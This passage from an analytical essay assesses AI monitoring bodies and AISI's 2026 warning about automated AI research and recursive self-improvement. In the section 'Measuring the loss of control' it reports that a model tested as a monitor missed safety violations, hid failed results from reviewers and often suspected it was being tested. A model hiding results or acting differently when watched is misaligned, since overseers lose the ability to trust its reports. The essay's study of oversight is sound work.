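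Four of the UN panel's 40 members have their main jobs at large American technology companies, according to the Council on Foreign Relations. Tucker and colleagues list the panel's funders as Germany, Japan, Spain and the Omidyar Network Fund, and criticize the panel for not publishing the amounts or its members' declarations of interest. They say this is not evidence of capture. Virginia Dignum, one of Tucker's co-authors, sat on the UN advisory body that proposed the panel, so she is not hostile to the idea.

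Their more serious objection is that the panel criticises developers for testing their own products, yet relies heavily on benchmark scores and forecasts from developers and groups close to them. Excluding every company from the membership would not fix that, because developers could still withhold information about their models. According to the Ada Lovelace Institute, OpenAI withheld GPT-4's size, hardware and training method in 2023, citing competition and safety, so governments had to assess the model without those details.

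Monitoring bodies have made public statements that an industry in full control of them would have prevented, which is somewhat reassuring. METR publicly contradicted part of Anthropic's risk report while METR staff had access to the company, and AISI reports that it has broken the safeguards of every system it tested. But readers see only what these bodies publish, so they can't tell whether some tests were never proposed for fear of not being invited back.

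A monitoring body can make such omissions easier to find by registering its planned tests before it asks for access, then reporting which ones each company refused. The register costs almost nothing to keep. It also helps to ban fees from the companies and require a waiting period before senior staff may join them. A strict ban on hiring from industry would do more harm than good, since few people elsewhere have trained a frontier model.

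### An interest in alarming results

The opposite suspicion is that monitors exaggerate. A body that finds a growing danger can ask for more money, and many donors to AI safety groups already believe the danger is great.

Some of the best-known results from organisations that monitor AI made it look less capable or less dangerous. In a 2025 METR experiment, 16 experienced software developers took 19% longer on tasks when they could use AI tools, although they believed the tools had made them faster. METR published the result, and sceptics of AI have quoted it ever since. Epoch retested OpenAI's o3 and got a lower figure than OpenAI had. AISI underestimated the danger when it expected that no model would solve its Zero Energy test in 2026.

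These examples could be exceptions. A body can check itself for bias more systematically by recording its forecasts and counting how many miss in each direction. If it has no bias, the two counts should be about equal. Suppose that 15 of its 20 misses were too alarming. An unbiased forecaster would have 15 or more such misses out of 20 only about 2% of the time, if the forecasts were independent. Several forecasts about the same trend would count as little more than one.

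This test cannot detect a bias in the choice of subjects. Tucker and colleagues ask why the UN panel gave so much space to catastrophic risks and so little to the inequalities that present systems cause, and note that this emphasis matches the interests of the panel's most prominent members. The panel may have good reasons, but it hasn't explained how it ranked the topics.

Members of the panel have also argued against alarm. The Straits Times' *UN AI experts warn against ‘apocalyptic’ rhetoric on risks* quotes Joelle Barral, a panel member and Google DeepMind executive, saying that "investing in fear is not that helpful". Her employer has an interest in keeping people calm about AI, much as a campaign group has an interest in alarming them. Bengio advised separating what scientists know from what they can plausibly extrapolate, and readers can check whether a speaker has done this regardless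 of who the speaker is.

### Measurements that spur competitors

Publishing a measurement can speed up the thing it measures. AI companies use benchmark scores to advertise new models, and a public ranking shows every laboratory which result it has to beat. Governments may also try to speed up development when they learn that another country is ahead.

The Ada Lovelace Institute expects good information to calm such races, because a government that knows its rival is far from a dangerous system has less reason to hurry. The "missile gap" of the late 1950s only partly supports this. American politicians feared that the Soviet Union was far ahead in long-range missiles. By September 1961 satellite photographs had shown that it had very few, and the fear subsided. But the United States went on building hundreds of missiles for other reasons.

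The effect also depends on what the body ranks. AISI's figure for how long safeguards withstand attack gives companies something useful to compete on. A ranking of models by hacking skill gives them a worse target, though defenders need to know roughly how good attackers have become. A monitoring body could publish safeguard scores by company and report dangerous capabilities only as a range for the whole industry. This would do little to slow the companies, which already follow one another's models closely, but it would avoid giving them another reason to compete on dangerous capabilities.

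### From watching companies to watching people

The most worrying objection is that monitoring a technology could grow into monitoring everyone who might use it. The philosopher Nick Bostrom took that possibility seriously in "The Vulnerable World Hypothesis" (2019), which compares invention to drawing balls from an urn. Most so far have been white (beneficial) or grey (mixed). A black ball would be a technology that by default destroys the civilisation that invents it. One of his examples is a nuclear bomb that anyone could make from simple materials.

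Bostrom argues that if invention continues, civilisation will at some point become extremely likely to suffer devastation unless it leaves its "semi-anarchic default condition". In this condition, states can't reliably stop individuals or small groups from acting, there is no effective global governance, and people's motives vary so much that somebody would use a devastating technology. One possible way out is extremely effective policing. He imagines everyone wearing a "freedom tag", a device around the neck with cameras and microphones. Software would screen the recordings and pass suspicious ones to human officers. Bostrom doesn't propose introducing the tags now and acknowledges that a despot could abuse them, but he thinks the possibility of such a technology is a reason to consider developing the capacity for this kind of policing in advance.

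Even an accurate system of this kind would mostly flag innocent people. Suppose that one person in a million, or 8,000 of the world's 8 billion, would use a black-ball technology. A screen that caught 99% of them and wrongly flagged only 0.1% of everybody else would flag about 8 million innocent people, roughly a thousand for every dangerous person it caught. By the cost-loss rule, a large enough disaster could still justify investigating everyone flagged. Accepting that a black ball exists would therefore permit almost any intrusion, so the hypothesis needs strong evidence that one does.

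In *Metatechnological mapping and the Ye Wenjie effect*, Ćirković disputes the urn metaphor. He argues that inventions depend on earlier inventions, so researchers could map which technologies lead to which and find the dangerous ones before anyone invents them. He compares this to a mechanic, who can repair a car with thousands of parts because he knows roughly how they fit together. The map would resemble Cremer and Whittlestone's causal graphs on a much larger scale, and it would share a weakness with them, since new research adds unexpected links. It would also help anyone looking for a weapon. Ćirković puts the burden of proof on those who call the mapping impossible, but he offers it as a way to reduce the need for surveillance, so he should have to show that it works.

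He also argues that surveillance could enlarge the group it is meant to catch. He thinks that totalitarian rule drives some of its victims to want civilisation destroyed. He names the effect after Ye Wenjie, a character in Liu Cixin's novel *The Three-Body Problem* who invites aliens to invade the Earth after she is persecuted in China's Cultural Revolution. A novel isn't evidence of how common such people are, but if the effect is real, a model that treats the number of dangerous people as fixed will overstate the benefits of surveillance.

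AI monitoring today is far from mass surveillance. Only a few companies train frontier models, in buildings that satellites can see, so a monitoring body can inspect them without watching the public. The UN panel only summarises existing research, but the American delegation objected to it in February 2026, partly by warning of authoritarian governments and "controlled surveillance societies", the Inquirer reports.

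The objection will become stronger if dangerous AI becomes cheaper to build, as the estimates Barnett cites suggest it will. Rules that now apply to a handful of data centres would then have to cover offices and homes, or they would stop working. This is a reason to use limited monitoring while it is still enough.

Records of how people use AI already need protection because they contain private conversations. Whittlestone and Clark suggested that governments test commercial systems on existing datasets to avoid collecting new personal information. A law could limit a monitoring body to totals, such as the number of accounts a company closed for attempted crime, and require a court order for anything about a named person. It should also set an expiry date for each power, so that legislators must vote to renew it.

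### Several bodies at once

Each type of institution fails in a different way, so a country could spread the work over several. The benefit depends on how independent their mistakes are. If three bodies each miss 30% of real dangers and their mistakes are independent, all three will miss the same danger only 2.7% of the time.

Now suppose that in 20% of cases a company withholds the evidence from all three bodies, and that each body independently misses an eighth of the rest. Each still misses 30% of cases overall, and all three miss the same case just over 20% of the time. Adding two bodies removes only a third of the failures because all three depend on the same source, so a second source of data would help more than a fourth body.

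Much AI monitoring has this problem. AISI has used METR's data to check its own trend, and the UN panel's report includes a doubling time for AI tasks of four to seven months, according to The Straits Times article *Unchecked AI progress may pose catastrophic risks, UN panel warns*. Similar figures in three places may come from one set of experiments. Each body should say which of its numbers come from its own measurements.

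More bodies also mean more false alarms. If three independent bodies each raise a false alarm in 10% of harmless cases, at least one of them will do so in 27% of those cases. Requiring two to agree cuts this to about 3%. The three together would then miss 22% of real dangers, which is more than if one alarm were enough but less than the 30% that a single body misses. A government should need only one alarm to take cheap precautions, but it can wait for a second before taking expensive ones.

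Duplicated monitoring costs money, but the shortage of specialists is probably a bigger problem. If three institutes each want ten people who can test a frontier model, they may hire them from one another. Companies also have to answer similar questions several times, which gives them a plausible excuse for answering slowly. The Ada Lovelace Institute expected that if health, finance and transport regulators each assessed the same general-purpose model, they would make overlapping and perhaps conflicting demands, so it preferred a central office that deals with the developer and shares what it learns.

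If the monitors shared everything, the same error could again mislead all of them. A sensible division is to collect routine information once, on a single form, and repeat only the measurements that could trigger a costly decision. An executive agency with legal powers would collect the information. A non-profit with separate funding could rerun a sample of the agency's tests, and an office like OTA could tell legislators what the results mean and whether ministers had left anything out. Congress gave OTA an advisory council that included the heads of GAO and the Congressional Research Service, partly to keep the three from doing the same work. Critics still accused OTA of duplication, but the other two remained when it closed, and GAO eventually took up part of its work.

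## Judging a working system: the automation of AI research in 2026

However a country divides the work of monitoring, it needs a way to judge whether the arrangement works. Five questions apply to any monitoring system:

1. Could anyone see the risk in what the system measured?
2. How early did somebody report it?
3. Who checked the data?
4. Who received the warning?
5. What changed?

A system can do well on most of these and still fail. In Somalia in 2011 the warning bodies measured the right things, reported early and reached the donors, but little changed for months. With rofecoxib, voluntary reports barely showed the danger while the drug was on sale, so a faster response to them would not have helped.

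Asking only whether the harm happened is a poor test of a warning that people acted on, because their actions may have prevented the harm, though it is a fair test of a warning they ignored.

### When a heeded warning looks like a false alarm

Suppose a warning has a 50% chance of being true, and acting on it prevents 90% of the disasters that would otherwise happen. If people act, a year without disaster follows every false warning and 90% of true ones, so such a year only lowers the probability that the danger was real from 50% to 47%. If they do nothing, and a real danger would certainly cause a disaster, a year without one proves the warning false. People who act on a warning therefore lose nearly all chance of learning from the outcome whether it was right.

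The year-2000 computer problem is the standard example. To save memory, programmers had long stored years as two digits, so many computers would read 2000 as 1900. A program calculating interest on a loan from 1999 to 2000 might compute the loan's length as minus 99 years. The programmer Bob Bemer warned of the fault in print in 1971, but most organisations began repairs only in the 1990s. The US Commerce Department estimated the cost to the United States at about $100 billion.

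Very little broke on 1 January 2000. One of the more serious failures came to light months later in Sheffield, where a hospital computer had miscalculated the ages of pregnant women and given more than 150 of them wrong Down's syndrome screening results.

Little may have broken at the Y2K rollover because the repairs worked. Engineers had set the clocks forward on test copies of their systems and watched some of them fail, so the fault was real. The economist John Quiggin has defended another reading, that governments and consultants exaggerated the danger. Italy and Russia started late and spent far less, and many small American businesses made no repairs, yet they too had few serious problems.

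The comparison with Italy doesn't settle the matter, because Italian companies used software that foreign makers had already repaired, and some countries depended less on computers. Each reading is probably right about part of the $100 billion. The tests justified repairing banks and power stations, but organisations could have fixed many minor systems more cheaply after they failed. Nobody can now say how much of the money went to each.

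Unlike the year-2000 problem, the automation of AI research has no known date and cannot be rehearsed by setting a clock forward. The five questions are useful here because people can answer them before the outcome is known, so hindsight cannot distort the answers.

### What AISI told the prime minister

On 29 November 2026 AISI's directors wrote to the British prime minister, Andy Burnham, about the automation of AI research. The government published the letter the next day (Henry de Zoete and Nate Burnikell, *Letter to Prime Minister Andy Burnham from AI Security Institute*, 2026).

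De Zoete and Burnikell's main claim is that AI companies increasingly use AI to develop their next models. As a result, recursive self-improvement without human involvement "has come a lot closer in recent months", according to the Reuters report *Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action* in The Straits Times. De Zoete and Burnikell also wrote that nobody has reliable evidence that today's safety techniques will be adequate for much more capable systems.

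The danger they describe doesn't require full automation. In Inc. Russia's summary, AI systems produce more code and run more experiments than people can check, so the company hands the checking to other AI systems, and any faults those systems miss can then affect the next generation of models. The ability to monitor AI could therefore weaken as AI development speeds up.

De Zoete and Burnikell wrote that they "believe, though remain highly uncertain," that AI's capabilities could advance faster than people's ability to oversee and control them. According to Inc. Russia, they think automation could speed up progress considerably as early as 2027, but don't claim to know when or by how much. They say shortages of computing power and new training data could slow progress, as could models' inability to interpret ambiguous results by themselves.

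They also warned that signs of recursive self-improvement may appear only once it has begun, according to UA.News' *British PM to create AI committee*, citing Politico. This is plausible, because developers use their best models internally for months before anyone outside can test them. If it is true, a government that waits for a clear sign will act too late. But the warning is also hard to refute, because a lack of clear signs would be expected whether or not the danger is real. AISI therefore needs indicators that change before self-improvement begins, and that would look different if the danger were not growing.

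### Could anyone see the risk in what was measured?

Several measures of AI research automation existed by the end of November. The companies themselves produced most of them.

| Indicator | Producer | Readings |
|---|---|---|
| Share of Anthropic's AI research that Claude leads | Anthropic | Under 1% in February 2026, 26% in August |
| AI agents' work per OpenAI researcher per day | OpenAI | Half of an eight-hour day in early 2026, later nearly six such days |
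| List price of OpenAI's agent use, compared with researchers' pay excluding shares | OpenAI | About twice as much in September 2026 |
| Pace of improvement in Anthropic's models | METR, using Anthropic's data | About 1.9 times the pace of March 2024 to October 2025 |
| How well OpenAI's base models predict text | OpenAI | Similar for GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, then much better by GPT-6.2 |

Claude "leads" a piece of research when it does most of the work under human supervision. Inc. Russia reports that AI contributes substantially to over 90% of Anthropic's research, but that the company has not yet recorded a fully autonomous process for developing a new model.

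Claude's share of projects could have risen from under 1% to 26% in six months without any human work disappearing. Suppose researchers led 99 projects in February and Claude led one. If the researchers still led 99 in August and Claude led 35 small new ones that nobody would otherwise have attempted, its share would be 26%. Anthropic would have to publish the number and size of the projects to show how much of the rise came from such projects.

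OpenAI's figures measure activity. Each researcher now directs about twelve times as much agent work as in early 2026, but that includes any work that turns out to be useless. The comparison with salaries uses the prices that OpenAI charges customers, which may be well above its own costs. The comparison still shows that the company is using a lot of computing power it could have sold, which it would be very unlikely to do if the agents were no help.

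METR tried to measure what this activity achieves using Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many test scores into one number. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that scores have risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as in the comparison period, with a 95% range of 1.5 to 2.8. Different choices in the analysis gave results from 1.1 to 2.9. Overall, METR judges that progress on well-specified tasks has roughly doubled in pace, though it would not be surprised by a factor of 1.3 or 3.

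METR's rough guess is that AI accounts for about 80% of the acceleration. If the pace rose from 1 to 1.9, AI would have contributed about 0.7 of the extra 0.9, and without it the pace would have been about 1.2. METR is confident, however, that faster growth in computing power did not cause the acceleration, according to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026).

The timing of warnings depends heavily on how fast a danger grows. If a danger that doubled every 4 months began growing twice as fast, it would double every 2. For a response that takes 12 months, the alarm would then have to be raised at 1.6% of the level at which harm begins, instead of 12.5%.

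### Predicting text as a measure of progress

In November OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, proposed that developers compare the perplexity of their base models. A base model has completed pretraining, in which it learns to predict text, but has had no further training to reason or follow instructions. Mowshowitz, in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, quotes Pachocki's argument that the industry urgently needs shared measures for safety, even though OpenAI's figures also help its competitors.

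Perplexity measures how well a model predicts text, and lower is better. It is the inverse of the geometric mean of the probabilities the model gave to the tokens that actually came next. If that mean is one in eight, the perplexity is 8, the same as if the model were guessing at random among eight options.

The measure doesn't capture anything that happens after pretraining. Mowshowitz points out that GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, released almost three years apart, score about the same. OpenAI's progress in that period came almost entirely from post-training, especially the shift to models that reason before they answer. A monitoring body that followed only perplexity would have reported little progress during years when METR's time horizons rose from minutes to hours. Pretraining began to improve again with GPT-5.3, and perplexity drops sharply from there to GPT-6.2 and an unreleased successor.

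Comparisons between companies are also difficult because developers divide text into tokens differently. For example, two models might predict a passage equally well, with 100 bits of surprise in total. If one developer's software splits the passage into 20 tokens, that model averages 5 bits per token, which gives a perplexity of 2⁵ = 32. If the other's splits it into 25, the average is 4 bits and the perplexity is 16. Dividing the total surprise by the number of characters would solve this problem, but the models would still need to predict the same text, and none of them could have seen it in training. OpenAI acknowledges that it used only a small amount of such text.

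Perplexity is therefore useful alongside test scores but a poor substitute for them. It also measures how good the models are, not how much of the research AI does.

### Evidence against a large speed-up

In August Anthropic's public risk report stated that AI had made its research significantly faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2". The company had found no sustained doubling of its pace. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) explains that the private version was less definite. Anthropic's central estimate was just below two, and the company thought this was more likely to be too high than too low, but that the true figure could plausibly exceed two. METR used numbers from the private version to calculate that one leading indicator implied an acceleration of 1.97. These figures are broadly consistent with METR's later estimate of 1.9. The public report differs mainly in how it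 described a number very close to two.

The exact value matters because Anthropic's safety policy sets a threshold for "dramatically accelerated progress". According to *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026), the company crosses it when its overall progress is, or is about to be, twice as fast as the fastest sustained rate before AI contributed much, and AI is a plausible cause. Anthropic told prospective investors in November that it "may imminently meet" this threshold. Cotra thinks Anthropic has already met it, though she took no part in METR's study and did not see the unredacted report.

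The measured acceleration depends on the comparison period. METR warns that progress between 2023 and 2025 may have been unusually slow. If the fastest earlier rate was 1.3 times METR's baseline, an acceleration of 1.9 shrinks to about 1.5, well below the threshold. METR got 1.4 when it included models from all developers. Bot Mutiny reports two possible explanations. The index may have underrated Anthropic's earlier models, making its recent progress look faster than it was, or Anthropic may tune its models less closely to benchmarks than its competitors do.

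Ramez Naam is more sceptical. In a September 2026 post, *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?*, he read OpenAI's results on real research tasks as flat. If he is right, OpenAI's agents are doing much more work without getting much better at the difficult parts. That is consistent with OpenAI having automated many routine tasks, which would still be a large change in how research happens. Flat results are weaker evidence about the future, because a success rate can stay flat for months and then rise with the next model.

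A shortage of computing power could limit the speed-up even if the agents keep improving. Let s be the share of research time that AI can speed up, and k the factor by which it does so. The whole process then speeds up by:

1 / (1 − s + s/k)

Suppose half of research time goes on writing code and analysing results, and the other half on waiting for experiments to run. If AI makes the first half 12 times as fast, the whole process becomes only 1.85 times as fast. Even if the first half took no time, the whole process would be only twice as fast. This may explain why Anthropic's employees estimated in informal polls that the latest model made them up to 12 times as fast, while METR found that the company's progress had roughly doubled. METR treats the polls as very weak evidence, partly because a faster employee doesn't make the whole company equally fast.

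The limit moves if AI also finds ways to get the same result from smaller experiments. A METR employee who writes as Tenobrus, speaking for himself, thinks more efficient use of computing is a very large part of the acceleration. METR saw no major obstacle in algorithms, computing or data to further progress in the next 12 months. Infobae notes that METR has little confidence in this, because its understanding of the possible obstacles changed several times during the study.

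Cotra's naive extrapolation assumes that the acceleration compounds, and it implies superintelligence within a year. That is a reason to prepare, but a weak basis for a forecast. The extrapolation also assumes that no bottleneck will limit progress once AI has sped up everything else. In a post reproduced by ETV Bharat, Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish summarised METR's findings as showing that AI cannot yet, by itself, make the most important contributions to training a model.

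### Measuring the loss of control

All the indicators so far concern capability, but the danger also depends on whether people can still check what AI does. AISI gathered some evidence on this by testing GPT-6.2 Astra as a monitor of another model. Astra missed 19% of the known safety violations in the transcripts it reviewed, according to *UK Warns AI Is Outpacing Human Oversight* (Faisal, 2026). When it could also read the other model's reasoning, it missed 51%, perhaps because the reasoning led it to classify the conduct as acceptable. AISI also found that Astra hid failed results from reviewers. Astra suspected it was being tested in 85% of runs, so any good conduct in those runs is harder to trust.

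Human checking is already rare. About 30,000 agents work at the same time on Anthropic's internal platform, according to ai-monitor's *#waskannschonpassieren* (2026). Of roughly 100,000 transcripts that an automated system flagged, people read about 50, or one in 2,000. If 100 of the flagged transcripts were serious and staff had picked at random, they would have had about a 5% chance of reading any of those 100. Staff presumably start with the worst-looking cases, which improves their chances if the software ranks the cases well.

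The answer to the first question is mixed. Anyone who followed these measures could see that AI was taking over more research and that progress was probably speeding up. There is much less evidence on oversight, only a few readings without a trend. Nobody has a measure of how close AI research is to continuing without people. AISI could fill part of this gap by repeating its monitoring test on every new model and publishing the share of violations missed. If that share fell while automation increased, there would be less reason for alarm.

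### How early did somebody report it?

In April 2025, well before the data appeared, *Bare Minimum Mitigations for Autonomous AI Development* warned that automated AI development could leave governments unable to recognise new threats in time. It proposed that safeguards be ready by the time agents become strong autonomous researchers. In May 2026, six months before the letter, the AI Security Institute published a report on whether AI would become harder to oversee.

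| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| April 2025 | Researchers warn that governments may notice too late |
| February 2026 | Claude leads under 1% of Anthropic's AI research |
| May 2026 | AISI reports on the future of AI oversight |
| August 2026 | Claude leads 26% |
| September 2026 | Anthropic publishes the 26% figure |
| 5 November 2026 | METR publishes its estimate of Anthropic's pace |
| 29 November 2026 | AISI writes to the prime minister |

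The 26% figure was about three months old when it reached Burnham. If Claude's share of research leadership followed an S-shaped curve through the two published readings, Claude would have led about two-thirds of the research by then. Two points are not enough to establish such a curve, and the easiest projects to automate probably came first. The calculation only shows how much can change between readings, and monthly figures would make it unnecessary.

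Later estimates of the speed-up also tended to be higher. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) lists estimates of at least 1.5 in the safety document for Claude Opus 5.5, about 1.7 in the one for Haiku 5.5, and about 1.9 from METR. METR's figure was higher than Haiku's because METR included models that Anthropic had not yet released. Anyone relying on released models would have seen less of the acceleration at that time.

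The letter came before any confirmed case of recursive self-improvement, the event AISI fears, but it was late given how slowly government moves. If automation speeds up progress considerably in 2027, ministers had between one and 13 months to prepare. That is long enough to agree on voluntary standards or use existing powers, but probably too short to write a new law and bring it into force. Nobody can yet say whether this was enough time, because nobody knows the danger level.

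### Who checked the data?

METR provided the strongest outside check, with the equivalent of about two and a half full-time staff at Anthropic. Most but apparently not all of the METR staff involved judged that the pace had about doubled.

Readers cannot repeat that check. METR says that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, and that its own researchers and Anthropic's are very uncertain how to combine them. When experts who have seen all the evidence disagree about what it means, redacting it deprives the public of more than redacting a single clear number would. In November McCandlish promised that Anthropic would publish its own analysis of the pace within weeks, including where the company stands on its threshold. That analysis will add detail, but it will not be an independent check.

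Other figures have had less scrutiny. Faisal notes that nobody has independently audited OpenAI's agent use or Anthropic's 26%. Anthropic disclosed in September that its own models had made the ratings behind its index, so Claude was helping to judge how much of the research Claude led. A small team of outside researchers could rate a random sample of the same projects and publish how often their ratings matched the models'.

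AISI tested GPT-6.2 Astra itself, so those results don't depend on OpenAI's claims. But it had less access to Anthropic, which had reportedly withheld a new model from it in September; LBC's *PM acknowledges AI ‘risks’* also reports this. De Zoete and Burnikell acknowledged that many of their statistics rely on the developers' internal assessments.

The checking of one company's pace of progress was therefore good, but the checking of how much research AI does was weak, and OpenAI's internal figures were almost unchecked. These companies have reasons to err in either direction, since a high figure impresses investors and a low one may help a company stay below its own safety thresholds.

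### Who received the warning?

De Zoete and Burnikell wrote directly to the head of government, who made the warning public within a day. He discussed it on 30 November with the Liaison Committee, the senior MPs who question the prime minister, and sent them his *PM letter to Liaison Committee on AI* (2026). The Prime Minister's Office's *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026) adds that he had spoken to Amodei and to Demis Hassabis, who chairs Google DeepMind, two days earlier, and planned to speak to Altman. This was a very good start compared with the warnings about Somalia, which staff forwarded by email without knowing who would decide.

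Burnham could publicise the warning and negotiate, but could not order a developer to slow down or open its records. Anthropic and OpenAI are American and train their models mainly outside Britain. The US government has far more influence over them, and in June it used export controls to make Anthropic disable two models. But the Trump administration has encouraged AI companies to police themselves, as ETV Bharat reports, and the White House Accord on Super Intelligence is voluntary.

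### What changed?

Burnham announced several measures on the day he published the letter, and Anthropic announced one of its own.

| Response | Position in early December 2026 | Effect on developers |
|---|---|---|
| UK cabinet committee on AI, chaired by Burnham | Announced | None directly |
| AISI standards for monitoring models, disclosing automated research and managing risk | Drafts due before a G20 meeting in Miami on 14 and 15 December | Voluntary |
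| "Manchester Compact", an agreement among the G20 group of large economies | Proposed for Britain's G20 presidency in 2027 | Depends on what members agree |
| 14-day wait before Anthropic uses a new frontier model | Company commitment, starting with its next such model | Delays one developer slightly |
| US reliance on companies to police themselves | No change reported | None |

The compact has four principles. People must be able to tell when AI is going wrong and intervene. Developers must disclose risks and report incidents quickly. Independent experts must be able to check how developers manage those risks. The public must be able to trust that AI serves good purposes. Disclosure and independent checks would help most with the weaknesses in the current data, provided the compact gave the experts a right to see internal records.

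The letter was only one cause of these measures. Burnham began calling the companies before the letter's formal date, after talking to AISI. A cyberattack had taken services at the Department for Work and Pensions offline the week before, and he said that AI had probably helped the attackers. He counted more AI-assisted attacks in November than in the previous six months combined. A government may find an attack that stops people's payments more persuasive than a graph. The Budget had already provided £500 million for testing frontier AI, improving cyber defences and protecting public services, and Amodei published his plan for a wait on the same day as the letter, so neither is good evidence that AISI's warning worked.

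The G20 leaders will meet in Britain in November 2027, about 12 months after the letter. Anything that doubles every 4 months will be eight times as large by then, or 64 times as large if the doubling time fell to 2 months. Burnham said the summit would be too late, so the Miami meeting is the first real test of whether other governments will act.

Different people are paying attention since the warning, but companies have so far changed very little about how they automate their research. A week is too short to expect much more, but the announced measures also don't specify what measurement would oblige the cabinet committee, AISI or a developer to act. The standards could specify, for example, that if outside measurements put a developer's pace at twice an agreed baseline for two quarters in a row, the developer must give AISI access within 14 days to the models it uses for research.

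AISI could also make its warning easier to judge later by publishing what it expects by June 2027 if nothing changes, such as the share of research that AI leads and the share of violations that AI monitors miss. It could state which readings would make it less worried. If governments act and nothing terrible happens, people will still argue about whether the danger was real, as they do about the Y2K bug, but they will have a forecast to check.
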